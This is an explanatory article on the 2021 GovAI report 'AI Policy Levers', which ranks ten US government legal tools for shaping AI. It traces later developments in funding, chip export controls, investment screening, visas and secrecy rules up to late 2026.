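# "AI Policy Levers": the 2021 GovAI report on the US government's tools to shape AI

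## What the 2021 report covered and how it ranked ten levers

*AI Policy Levers*, by Fischer, Leung and colleagues, reviews ten legal tools, or "levers", that the United States government could use to shape artificial intelligence for reasons of national security. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then a research group within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it in March 2021. At that time, US law already allowed the government to fund research, refuse visas and forbid companies to sell chips abroad, and many such powers dated from the Cold War. For each lever, the report explains its legal basis, who decides on its use and how earlier governments used it. It ranks the levers by its estimate of how likely the government is to use them on AI.

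The eight authors were Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung, Cullen O'Keefe, Stefan Torges, Saif Khan, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. An early version of the project appears in the slides of Dafoe (2019), *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, under the name "Levers of Influence", with Fischer, Leung, O'Keefe and Dafoe as its researchers. The slide lists four research questions: what levers the US government has over AI companies, what levers the companies have over the government, how each side is likely to use its levers as AI develops, and how these levers compare with those in other countries. "AI Policy Levers" covers the first question and part of the third, and leaves the rest for later research. Two of the authors later worked in government. Khan was a director at the National Security Council and then the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according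 to his biography at the think tank IFP (*Saif Khan*). Leung became vice-chair of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Fischer and colleagues wrote mainly for other AI governance researchers. They started with levers they knew from their earlier work, asked experts on the law of strategic technologies for more, and based their analysis on public sources and what experts told them. Other experts and practitioners commented on the report before publication. The authors did not search systematically for levers, and they say the list is incomplete. They make no recommendations. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, distinguishes research that clarifies the problem, identifies options, or prescribes policy, and the report belongs in the second group.

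### What counts as a lever

Fischer and colleagues list tools that are domestic, formal, direct and based on existing legislation. Domestic tools are those that most directly support or constrain people and organisations based in the US. Formal tools have a law or an explicit regulation behind them. The directness criterion excludes tools that work by changing incentives.

Visa rules pass the first test because they limit whom American companies can hire, even though the people they turn away are foreigners. "AI Policy Levers" includes export controls and limits on foreign investment for a similar reason, since they constrain how American companies raise money and plan their business. Diplomacy, foreign intelligence and military operations fail the test because they act mainly on other states.

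A tax credit for AI research is domestic and formal, and it could rest on an existing statute, but it fails the third test because it only changes a company's incentives. The distinction is not sharp, since research grants also work by offering money and are part of the first lever on the list. The difference is presumably that a funding agency picks the project, and some agencies also steer it.

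The fourth test is the hardest to apply. It requires existing legislation, but that legislation need not apply to AI in its present form. The born secret doctrine therefore qualifies. This rule in US atomic energy law classifies certain nuclear information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that AI would need a similar law of its own, but they include the doctrine to show the full range of controls that the government has used.

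"AI Policy Levers" defines "AI technologies" broadly, to include both AI systems and the computer hardware that runs them. Several of the levers work much better on hardware than on software. For example, the main powers of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, are relevant where quantity and production capacity matter. They therefore suit chip factories better than algorithms, which have no production capacity. The report still gives each lever a single likelihood covering both hardware and software.

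### Six goals in three pairs

Fischer and colleagues sort the goals a government could pursue with a lever into three pairs. In each pair, the government either builds up an asset or deprives a rival of it. One asset is the technology itself. The US may want to make or keep it available to its own defence and intelligence agencies, or to undermine a rival's ability to use it. Another is industry, which the US can strengthen at home or weaken in the rival country. The third is insight into who is developing what, which the US can gain for itself or deny to the rival.

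Export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, fall on the denying side of two pairs. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival keeps them out of its military programmes and deprives its companies of parts. The ban can also weaken the domestic industry, because American chipmakers lose customers. "AI Policy Levers" lists this among the downsides of export controls.

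The grid lists five levers that can deprive a rival of insight, but only one, federal funding, that can help the US gain it. Fischer and colleagues note that a National Science Foundation grant gives the government little access to the work, while a classified project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's funder of breakthrough technology, gives it a great deal. The grid therefore includes no lever for finding out what a private AI company is doing with its own money.

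The six goals do not include safety. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compiled a comparable list of 15 levers under three goals, one of which is "safe, values-driven deployment". Fischer and colleagues asked only about national security motives, and their ranking does not estimate how likely the government is to use a lever to prevent accidents.

### The ranking

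The authors give likelihood in words. The right-hand column below keeps their wording.

| Rank | Lever | What the government does | Likelihood of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Federal R&D funding | Pays for research through grants and contracts | "Already in use. Further use likely." |
| 2 | Foreign investment restrictions | Limits foreign investment in US companies | "Already in use. Further use likely." |
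| 3 | Export controls | Requires licences for certain exports | "Already in use. Further use likely." |
| 4 | Visa vetting | Screens foreign students, researchers and workers, and refuses some | "Already in use, to a limited extent. Further use plausible." |
| 5 | Expanded visa pathways | Admits more foreign talent | "Major reforms unlikely"; targeted changes depend on "the political climate & administration" |
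| 6 | Secrecy orders | Bars disclosure of what is in a patent application | "Some chance it is already in use in isolated cases"; extensive use "highly unlikely outside of national security crises" |
| 7 | Prepublication screening | Invites researchers to submit papers for a security check before they appear | "Unlikely outside of substantial rise in national security concerns" |
| 8 | Defense Production Act | Requires companies to supply goods and services for national defence | "Unlikely outside of substantial rise in national security concerns" |
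| 9 | Antitrust enforcement | Acts against companies with market power, or holds back from doing so | "Unlikely for uses directly motivated by national security concerns" |
| 10 | Born secret doctrine | Classifies a whole class of information in advance | "Very unlikely outside of substantial rise in national security concerns" |

"AI Policy Levers" uses only seven different phrases to describe the ten levers it ranks. The first three levers have the same wording, as do the seventh and eighth, so the difference between first and third place deserves little weight.

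The ranking also covers only use for explicit national security purposes. The government had often brought antitrust actions against chip companies, including Intel and Qualcomm, but Fischer and colleagues still ranked antitrust ninth because those actions were meant to protect competition.

### The argument behind the order

Fischer and colleagues explain their judgments lever by lever but never give a single argument for the overall ranking. The argument below is a reconstruction from their introduction, sections on individual levers and conclusion.

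1. A lever becomes available when the government can justify it on national security grounds. In ordinary peacetime politics many levers carry a high political cost, and the cost falls as people perceive a greater threat.
2. Many of the levers date from the Cold War, when the government led research in the fields it wanted to control. Companies lead AI research. They can sue the government, move to another country or threaten to, and arrange their operations so as to stay out of American reach.
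3. The US and the Soviet Union traded little. The leading countries in AI (the US, Canada, Britain and China) and in chips (the US, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and increasingly China) depend on one another's goods, so limits on trade and visas hurt the country that imposes them.
4. AI researchers publish openly and fast, across organisations and borders. Nuclear physics and cryptography were for a time largely classified, government-led fields, and secrecy was easier to keep where it was already the habit.
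5. In 2021 the perceived threat was too small to justify these costs for tools that compel or silence people inside the US.
6. So the levers already in use come first, and the tools of compulsion and secrecy come last.

To support the premise about companies, Fischer and colleagues report that the federal share of American research spending fell from 65% in 1960 to 24% in 2016. In semiconductors, the government was spending about $1.5 billion a year, while American industry spent $38.7 billion in 2018.

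"AI Policy Levers" lists five levers that risk backlash or friction with private AI actors: secrecy orders, prepublication screening, the Defense Production Act, antitrust and the born secret doctrine. These are also the five lowest-ranked levers. Federal funding, at the top of the ranking, is the only lever with no listed downside.

The trade premise fits the ranking less well. Dependence on trade adds to the drawbacks of investment restrictions, export controls and visa vetting, yet these rank second, third and fourth. They would rank lower if drawbacks alone set the order. Precedent is the likelier explanation. Congress had widened the review of foreign investment in 2018, and the Commerce Department already controlled exports across much of the chip supply chain. "AI Policy Levers" seems to treat trade dependence more as a limit on how far the government will push these levers than as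 a reason to doubt it will use them.

Compulsion doesn't explain every ranking in the lower half. Prepublication screening would be voluntary for researchers without federal money, yet it ranks below secrecy orders, which inventors must obey or face a fine or prison. This is probably because the patent office already had thousands of secrecy orders in force, on inventions of all kinds, while screening AI research would need a new procedure and the cooperation of researchers who saw little reason for it.

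"AI Policy Levers" draws on the history of cryptography for support. Until the 1970s, the US government owned the research and employed most of the researchers. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and companies began to sell it. The National Security Agency tried to limit publication, and export rules restricted the sale of strong encryption abroad. Both efforts weakened over time, and in January 2000 the White House made it much easier for companies to export encryption for retail use. AI in 2021 looked more like cryptography at the end of this period than at the start, which is a good reason to rank controls on publication low. But industry opposition also weakened the export controls on encryption, yet the report ranks export controls third. Such controls may work better on chips, since hardware is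 harder to smuggle than code.

### Objections to the method

A high rank does not mean that a lever works. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they did not assess the levers comprehensively. They rank investment restrictions second, although they doubt that the benefits to the US will outweigh the costs in the longer term. Antitrust is ninth, even though they grant that it could be a powerful tool for getting access to AI technologies.

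The likelihoods also have no probabilities and, in the ranking itself, no dates. "Further use likely" is true if the government makes one more grant in any later year, so the forecast was hard to get wrong for the three levers with that label. Fischer and colleagues concede that their inferences are "necessarily somewhat subjective" but say they tried to make the reasoning transparent. That is a reasonable approach for a first survey, because later readers can check each reason even where the verdict is too vague to check.

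The crisis condition is a worse problem because it makes the ranking hard to disprove. It says some levers are unlikely to be used unless national security concern rises substantially, and some version of it covers the whole bottom half of the list. (The ranking omits it for antitrust, but the conclusion adds it.) The judgment about the Defense Production Act, for example, would be right if the government never used the act on AI, and also if it did, since concern would presumably have risen. Only use of the lever while concern stayed flat would count against the judgment, and "AI Policy Levers" offers no measure of concern that would settle whether it had. "AI Policy Levers" does ask, among its questions for later research, what changes could shift the relative likelihoods. Until someone answers that, the best available test is to look at the reasons officials gave for using a lever and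 at whether the threat they cited was new.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that Congress could give the government much stronger powers if concern were high enough, and that a president has wartime and crisis authority, but they leave both out of the ranking. Existing powers are hard to separate from new legislation. Investment review, ranked second, gained its reach over minority stakes in technology companies from the 2018 statute, so a 2017 ranking would have had to omit that power. A rise in concern large enough to lift the constraints on the lower-ranked levers would also make new laws easier to pass. In a crisis, the ten levers would compete with tools the report did not rank.

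## Funding, foreign investment and export controls

By 2021 the US government was already using the three top-ranked levers on AI or chips, so "Further use likely" was a safe forecast for each. It has since used all three more heavily, partly in ways that Fischer and colleagues did not describe. It has taken a stake in Intel, restricted American investment in Chinese AI and claimed a share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales to China.

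### Federal funding

The government's degree of control over the research it funds depends on which agency awards the money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which had a budget of about $8.1 billion in fiscal 2019, invites applications and asks outside experts to judge their scientific merit and benefit to society. Its programme managers have little discretion to depart from that assessment. Researchers who receive grants are fully responsible for their work and may patent and license the results. The foundation funds only unclassified research.

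The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had $3.4 billion in the same year, sets its own objectives. According to Fischer and colleagues, a programme manager finds teams to pursue an objective, reviews their progress against preset milestones and influences the technical direction throughout. DARPA and the developer negotiate intellectual property in advance. DARPA usually lets the developer commercialise the technology but keeps a licence to use and share the technical data for government purposes, so the government could pass a company's code to a competitor working on a federal contract. DARPA also classifies many of these projects.

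Funding terms cover only the research that the government pays for. By 2016, the government funded only about a quarter of American research, and the US share of world research spending had fallen from 69% in 1960 to 28%. In 1960, a federal programme could steer a good part of the world's research, but this was no longer true when companies began to build large AI models.

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, wanted to reverse the trend. In March 2021 it urged the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, about four times the NSF's whole budget in 2019. Congress had provided a little over $1.1 billion for fiscal 2020. Meeting the target by annual doubling meant spending $2 billion in 2022 and $4 billion in 2023. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* put actual spending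 in 2022 at $1.7 billion and the president's request for 2023 at $1.8 billion. Spending grew, as the 2021 report predicted, but the request for 2023 was less than half of what the commission's plan required.

The White House's July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), sets research priorities but no comparable sum. It recommends a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. It also directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding where those rules could make it less effective. This use of funding targets state legislatures and works through incentives, so it falls outside the 2021 report's definition of a lever.

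A defence act authorised subsidies for US chip factories at the start of 2021, but Congress did not fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. That act provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing, far more than the government had been spending on semiconductor research. Companies that take the manufacturing money must agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The subsidy therefore supports the US chip industry while also restraining China's, but the 2021 grid lists only the first effect for federal funding.

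In August 2025 Intel announced that the Trump administration would invest $8.9 billion in its shares, for a stake of about 9.9%. $5.7 billion of this came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. On paper, the government has less say over Intel's engineering than a DARPA manager has over a small contractor's, but the warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories.

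### Foreign investment, inward and outward

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments for security risks and can recommend that the president block or unwind a deal. Its members represent sixteen departments and agencies. President Ford created it in 1975, and Congress gave the president the power to block acquisitions in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor. Chips were therefore a central concern for CFIUS long before AI was. In 2017 President Trump used the power to stop a Chinese-backed purchase of Lattice, an American maker of programmable chips.

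Until 2018 the committee could review only investments that might give a foreigner control of an American business. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, writing for the Pentagon's innovation unit, warned that Chinese investors were avoiding review through joint ventures, minority stakes and early investments in start-ups. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. CFIUS can now review a minority stake in a business that develops critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data, provided that the stake brings the investor at least one of three rights:

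- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat or observer on the board, or the right to nominate one;
- a part in the company's substantive decisions, other than by voting shares.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) normally could not review a foreign fund's purchase of 5% of an AI chip start-up if the fund received only dividends and voting rights. It could review the deal if the fund also got an observer at board meetings.

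The act defines critical technology largely by reference to the export control lists. When the Commerce Department adds a type of chip to its list, CFIUS can therefore examine foreign minority investors in more American companies. Because of this link, Fischer and colleagues expected the outcome of the Commerce Department's reviews to affect how CFIUS treated AI.

They also doubted that the reform would be worthwhile, since it blocks one narrow channel of technology transfer and deprives start-ups of capital. Bloomberg later reported, in November 2023, that CFIUS had made a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up. Rain lost a lead investor, and the case showed that CFIUS also acts against investors who are not Chinese.

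The newer rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. President Biden ordered them in August 2023, and the Treasury's regulations took effect in January 2025. American investors may not finance a Chinese developer whose model takes more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and they must notify the Treasury if it takes more than 10^23. The terms are stricter for models intended for military or surveillance use. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not approve deals one by one, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported or is unrestricted.

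Supporters of these limits on US investment in China argue that China already has money, but that US venture capitalists also bring contacts, advice and prestige. "AI Policy Levers" does not mention the limits, although the president could have imposed them in 2021. Biden later did so under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and the report had excluded crisis powers from its scope. In December 2025, Congress gave the restrictions their own legal basis and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

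### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In 2021 the US strictly controlled some chips relevant to AI, but Fischer and colleagues wrote that it "only minimally controls GPUs", the graphics processing units that train and run most large AI models. Nvidia designs most of these GPUs. Fischer and colleagues looked mainly to a Commerce Department review of "emerging technologies" for new controls. The review had opened in 2018 with a list that included neural networks and voice cloning. Companies and researchers objected to the list, and by 2021 the department had issued only a handful of controls, most of them after agreement with other countries.

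The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the controls that mattered in October 2022, through a different process. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category for high-performance chips and required a licence to send them to China, with a presumption that the bureau would refuse. The bureau acted without waiting for other countries. It said the need to control the chipmaking equipment in the same rule was too urgent for the emerging-technology procedure, which includes a period for public comment. The rule also covers chips made abroad with certain American software or technology, so it applies to chips from the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's products. The bureau's stated reasons were China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance of its citizens.

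The rule's reach depended heavily on how it defined "high-performance", as Nvidia's A100 and A800 chips show. In 2022 the rule controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Its transfer rate to and from other chips had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (ArentFox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia's specifications give it 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

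Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, with the same processing performance and a transfer rate of 400. It still scored 4,992, but its transfer rate was below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The second threshold made sense because large models train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But the A800 was still good for training them, even with a transfer rate one third lower.

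A year later the bureau dropped the transfer rate from the test. Under the 2023 thresholds listed by Export Compliance Daily, any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, including the A800, which scores 4,992. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 also needs one if its performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without the density rule, a designer could have avoided the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

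The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries from which chips might be sent on to China. It set a presumption of approval for most of these countries, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

### From the diffusion rule to November 2026

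The Biden administration's last rule, issued in January 2025, sought to control exports worldwide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes its three tiers. Close allies could import chips freely, while most other countries could import 50,000 advanced GPUs a year, or more if buyers met demanding security requirements. China and other adversaries could import effectively none. The rule also banned exporting to adversaries the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It was the first US export control written for model weights.

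The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026, and it also removed the category for model weights.

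Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip that scored below the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China for a 25% share. Raising money is not among the six goals in the 2021 report, and it is in tension with the goal of denial, because the government now gains from each sale it allows.

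The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation in January. Chips that score below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold, and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review instead of presumed refusal. The exporter must show that American customers will face no delay, and may ship to China no more than half the volume it ships within the United States. An American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States. Chips sent directly from another country still face presumed refusal, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first. The government can then collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

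Ten months later the bureau tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips in foreign data centres over the internet, because the chips never entered China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as a combined score of 12 million, or about 2,400 A100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

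The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips bound for American companies and their subsidiaries there if the supplier meets reporting requirements. So in late 2026 a Chinese company can apply to buy an H200 with some prospect of success, and it can rent a thousand of them in Malaysia only if the foreign provider holds a licence.

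### The price of trade dependence

The clearest evidence for Fischer and colleagues' premise that trade dependence makes restrictions costlier is an export control that the United States suspended in response to Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, which have little to do with AI but which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side suspended its measure for a year. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension to 10 January 2027.

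Lost sales have had a weaker effect. In May 2025 Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and forecast that it would lose $8 billion in sales the next quarter. But its revenue in the quarter of the charge was $44 billion, 69% more than a year before. Demand elsewhere was strong enough for the company to absorb the loss, which would have been very hard to foresee in 2021. The newest rule also has a financial cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since November, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

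The premise also overlooks that dependence makes export controls worth trying, even though it increases their drawbacks. US rules could hurt Chinese AI companies because China relied on chips that Nvidia designed and Taiwan made with American technology. The US and the Soviet Union traded too little for either to have had such leverage over the other.

Whether the chip export controls have worked is still disputed. Those who think they have can point to the effort Chinese companies have made to get around them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per installed chip, that would be about a million chips. A leak of that size reflects badly on enforcement, but buyers would not take the risk if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI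 company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

The controls may have backfired by weakening Nvidia's position in China. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei customers they would have struggled to win from Nvidia, and by September 2025 Beijing was telling its largest technology companies not to buy one of the chips that Nvidia had made for them. If China becomes able to meet its own demand for chips, the US will have lost both the sales and its leverage over China's supply.

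Supporters and critics of the export controls both cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and many commentators concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to use chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them. But DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 with a slower link, as the A800 was of the A100, and it was legal to sell to China until the 2023 rule. R1 is therefore better evidence about the gap in the first rule than about the controls that followed.

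Much of the disagreement is about how far an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in AI. Caputo argues that the controls assume developers make models more capable by training them on ever more computing power, and that this assumption was weakening by 2025 as companies turned to models that reason at length when they answer. Such models need less computing power in a single large training run but more each time somebody uses them, which also takes chips. A limit on training runs would miss this added use, while a limit on chips still restricts it, especially now that the November rule covers computing power for running models as well as for training them.

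## Visas, secrecy orders and control of publication

Chip controls do little to stop knowledge from spreading as researchers change jobs, publish papers and file patents. Five of the ten levers address this spread. Two are visa policies, and the other three keep research from becoming public: secrecy orders, prepublication screening and the born secret doctrine. Fischer and colleagues doubted that the government would make much use of those three for AI, largely because AI researchers published so openly. The leading American AI companies have since become much more secretive, which weakens that argument.

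### Visa vetting

A consular officer deciding on a visa for a foreign engineer can consult the Technology Alert List, the State Department's guide to sensitive fields and to countries that call for extra care. The current list is classified, but a leaked 2002 version already included artificial intelligence, pattern recognition and neural networks. If the applicant plans graduate study, research, teaching or paid work in a listed field, the officer can flag the case for a further name check under Visas Mantis, a programme dating from 1998. The officer may refuse the visa if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the applicant is coming to break or evade a law on the export of technology or sensitive information. The officer does not need proof that a transfer would take place. According to Fischer and colleagues, no public record shows how often officers use the list to refuse visas.

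Export law also applies after the engineer arrives. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to a Chinese employee in California, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export, and the company may need a licence. Visa vetting happens earlier, before the engineer can learn from an American employer.

President Trump's proclamation of 29 May 2020 made an applicant's past a ground for refusing a visa. Under the older procedure, the officer has to judge what the applicant intends to do. The proclamation suspends entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which puts civilian research to military use. An officer can therefore turn away a doctoral student in machine learning because of an earlier degree from a university with military links, even if the student never worked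 on a weapon. President Biden left the proclamation in force.

The case for vetting depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through long practice and can't easily write down. Fischer and colleagues consider it important in AI and unusually critical in chipmaking. Taiwan built its chip industry with the help of people who had earned doctorates at American universities, and China later hired more than 3,000 semiconductor engineers from Taiwan. But most large-scale transfers of data and intellectual property happen through hacking, investments and takeovers, which visa refusals don't prevent.

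### What vetting costs in talent

Vetting also keeps out or deters people whom American companies and universities want to hire. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked AI researchers where they might move and why. Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe worked on both this study and "AI Policy Levers". In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed the survey.

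Among respondents living outside the United States, 58% saw more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35% for Britain and 28% for Canada. Among those living in the United States, 69% said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada and between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

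The 69% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it includes American citizens, who were giving an opinion about other people's visas. Zwetsloot and colleagues also reported results for US residents with a first degree from another country, a rough proxy for non-citizens, and 40% of these said their current immigration difficulties were a factor in deciding whether to move. Only 17% of the researchers contacted completed the survey, and all of them answered before the 2020 proclamation and the pandemic.

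Professional opportunities mattered to 91% of respondents and ease of immigration to 47%. So the United States could probably make immigration quite difficult and still attract researchers, as it was already doing in 2019. Chinese researchers may be the exception. Among respondents with a first degree from China, 53% put their chance of moving to China above 25%. Vetting affects these researchers most, and one who gives up on an American visa may well take the same skills to a Chinese laboratory.

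### Visa policy since 2021

A government can also use visas to recruit. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States brought in about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians between 1945 and 1990, partly because the British, French and Soviet governments wanted them too. For AI, Fischer and colleagues list milder options from CSET, such as exempting AI workers from the annual caps on visas or creating a visa for people who commit to government AI projects. They also report the China analyst Matt Sheehan's objection that a green card, which grants permanent residence, might encourage Chinese researchers to try working in China because they could always come back, while the temporary H-1B visa for skilled workers gives them a reason to stay for at least a few years.

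President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, clarify the routes for people of extraordinary ability and modernise the H-1B rules. It could not raise the H-1B cap, which Congress sets. The cap is 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

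In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump said that a trade deal with China would let Chinese students attend American universities, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. This is hard to reconcile with a settled judgment that the students were a security risk, and the administration seems to have treated their visas partly as something to bargain with.

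In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers by proclamation. He cited national security, arguing that cheap foreign labour discourages Americans from careers in science and technology. But the fee is the same whatever the worker's nationality, so it makes recruitment harder from every country. A large AI company can afford it for a researcher it badly wants, while a university or a small start-up often can't.

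Twenty states challenged the fee, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. In July a court refused to revive it. The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary public comment process, which ran until 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). Trump meanwhile renewed the original fee while it was still blocked and added further limits on hiring skilled foreigners, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026). Neither fee was in effect in late September 2026.

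### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office checks applications against a classified list of sensitive technologies and refers worrying ones to a defence agency for review. If the review leads to a secrecy order, the office does not issue a patent, and the inventor must keep the invention secret and is often forbidden to sell or license it to anyone but the government. An order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner of patents can keep renewing it.

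Fischer and colleagues report that 5,915 secrecy orders were in force in 2020, 37 more than the year before. The total passed 6,000 in 2022. Nobody outside the government can tell how many concern AI, because the orders are secret. Inventors can claim compensation but rarely get it, since they would have to show what a secret invention could have earned on the open market. In one of the few successful cases, two inventors received $63,000 for an order that the Air Force sought.

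The act takes effect only when someone files for a patent. American law allows an inventor to publish first and file up to a year later, so a team can post a new training method online in January and apply for a patent in June. A secrecy order in July would come too late, because foreign laboratories would have had the method for six months. The act also doesn't affect a company that keeps the method as a trade secret. Chip designers are more exposed because they patent a great deal and publish little, although the largest could afford to fight an order in court.

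### The born secret doctrine

The born secret doctrine applies to nuclear information without any filing or decision by an official. The government also owns this information, even if a physicist worked it out at home with private money. Congress adopted the rule in 1946, after the Manhattan Project had kept the whole field secret for years.

The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the government sued the monthly magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, said he had used only public sources. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after other people independently published related information, so the courts never made a final ruling on whether the doctrine is constitutional. The case also showed that restraining one magazine could not stop other people from reaching the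 same conclusions from public sources.

Scientists and the public largely came to accept secrecy about nuclear weapons, probably because they agreed the weapons were dangerous. Fischer and colleagues expected a similar law for AI to meet much more resistance, including free speech challenges under the First Amendment. Such a law would be even harder to apply to chips, because much of the manufacturing takes place abroad and an American company can't have a secret design made in Taiwan without disclosing it.

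### How the NSA tried to control cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, began trying to limit cryptographic research in 1977. It told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research funding at the National Science Foundation, that federal law gave the agency exclusive control of the field. Weingarten disputed this. The NSA backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead, and the foundation agreed.

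In July of the same year, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its October conference might break the law on exporting weapons technology. The organisers passed the warning on to the speakers. Several universities supported their professors, and the conference went ahead as planned.

The NSA turned to secrecy orders in 1978, using one against a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and another against Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher. Davida went public and his chancellor denounced the agency, while Nicolai's case caused an outcry in the press. The NSA withdrew both orders.

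Its director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education brought academics and NSA staff together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because the members did not feel able to judge when secrecy was necessary. They proposed a voluntary system:

1. The NSA would define the topics that concerned it.
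2. It would invite authors working on those topics to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them for publication.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly, with an explanation of any changes it recommended.

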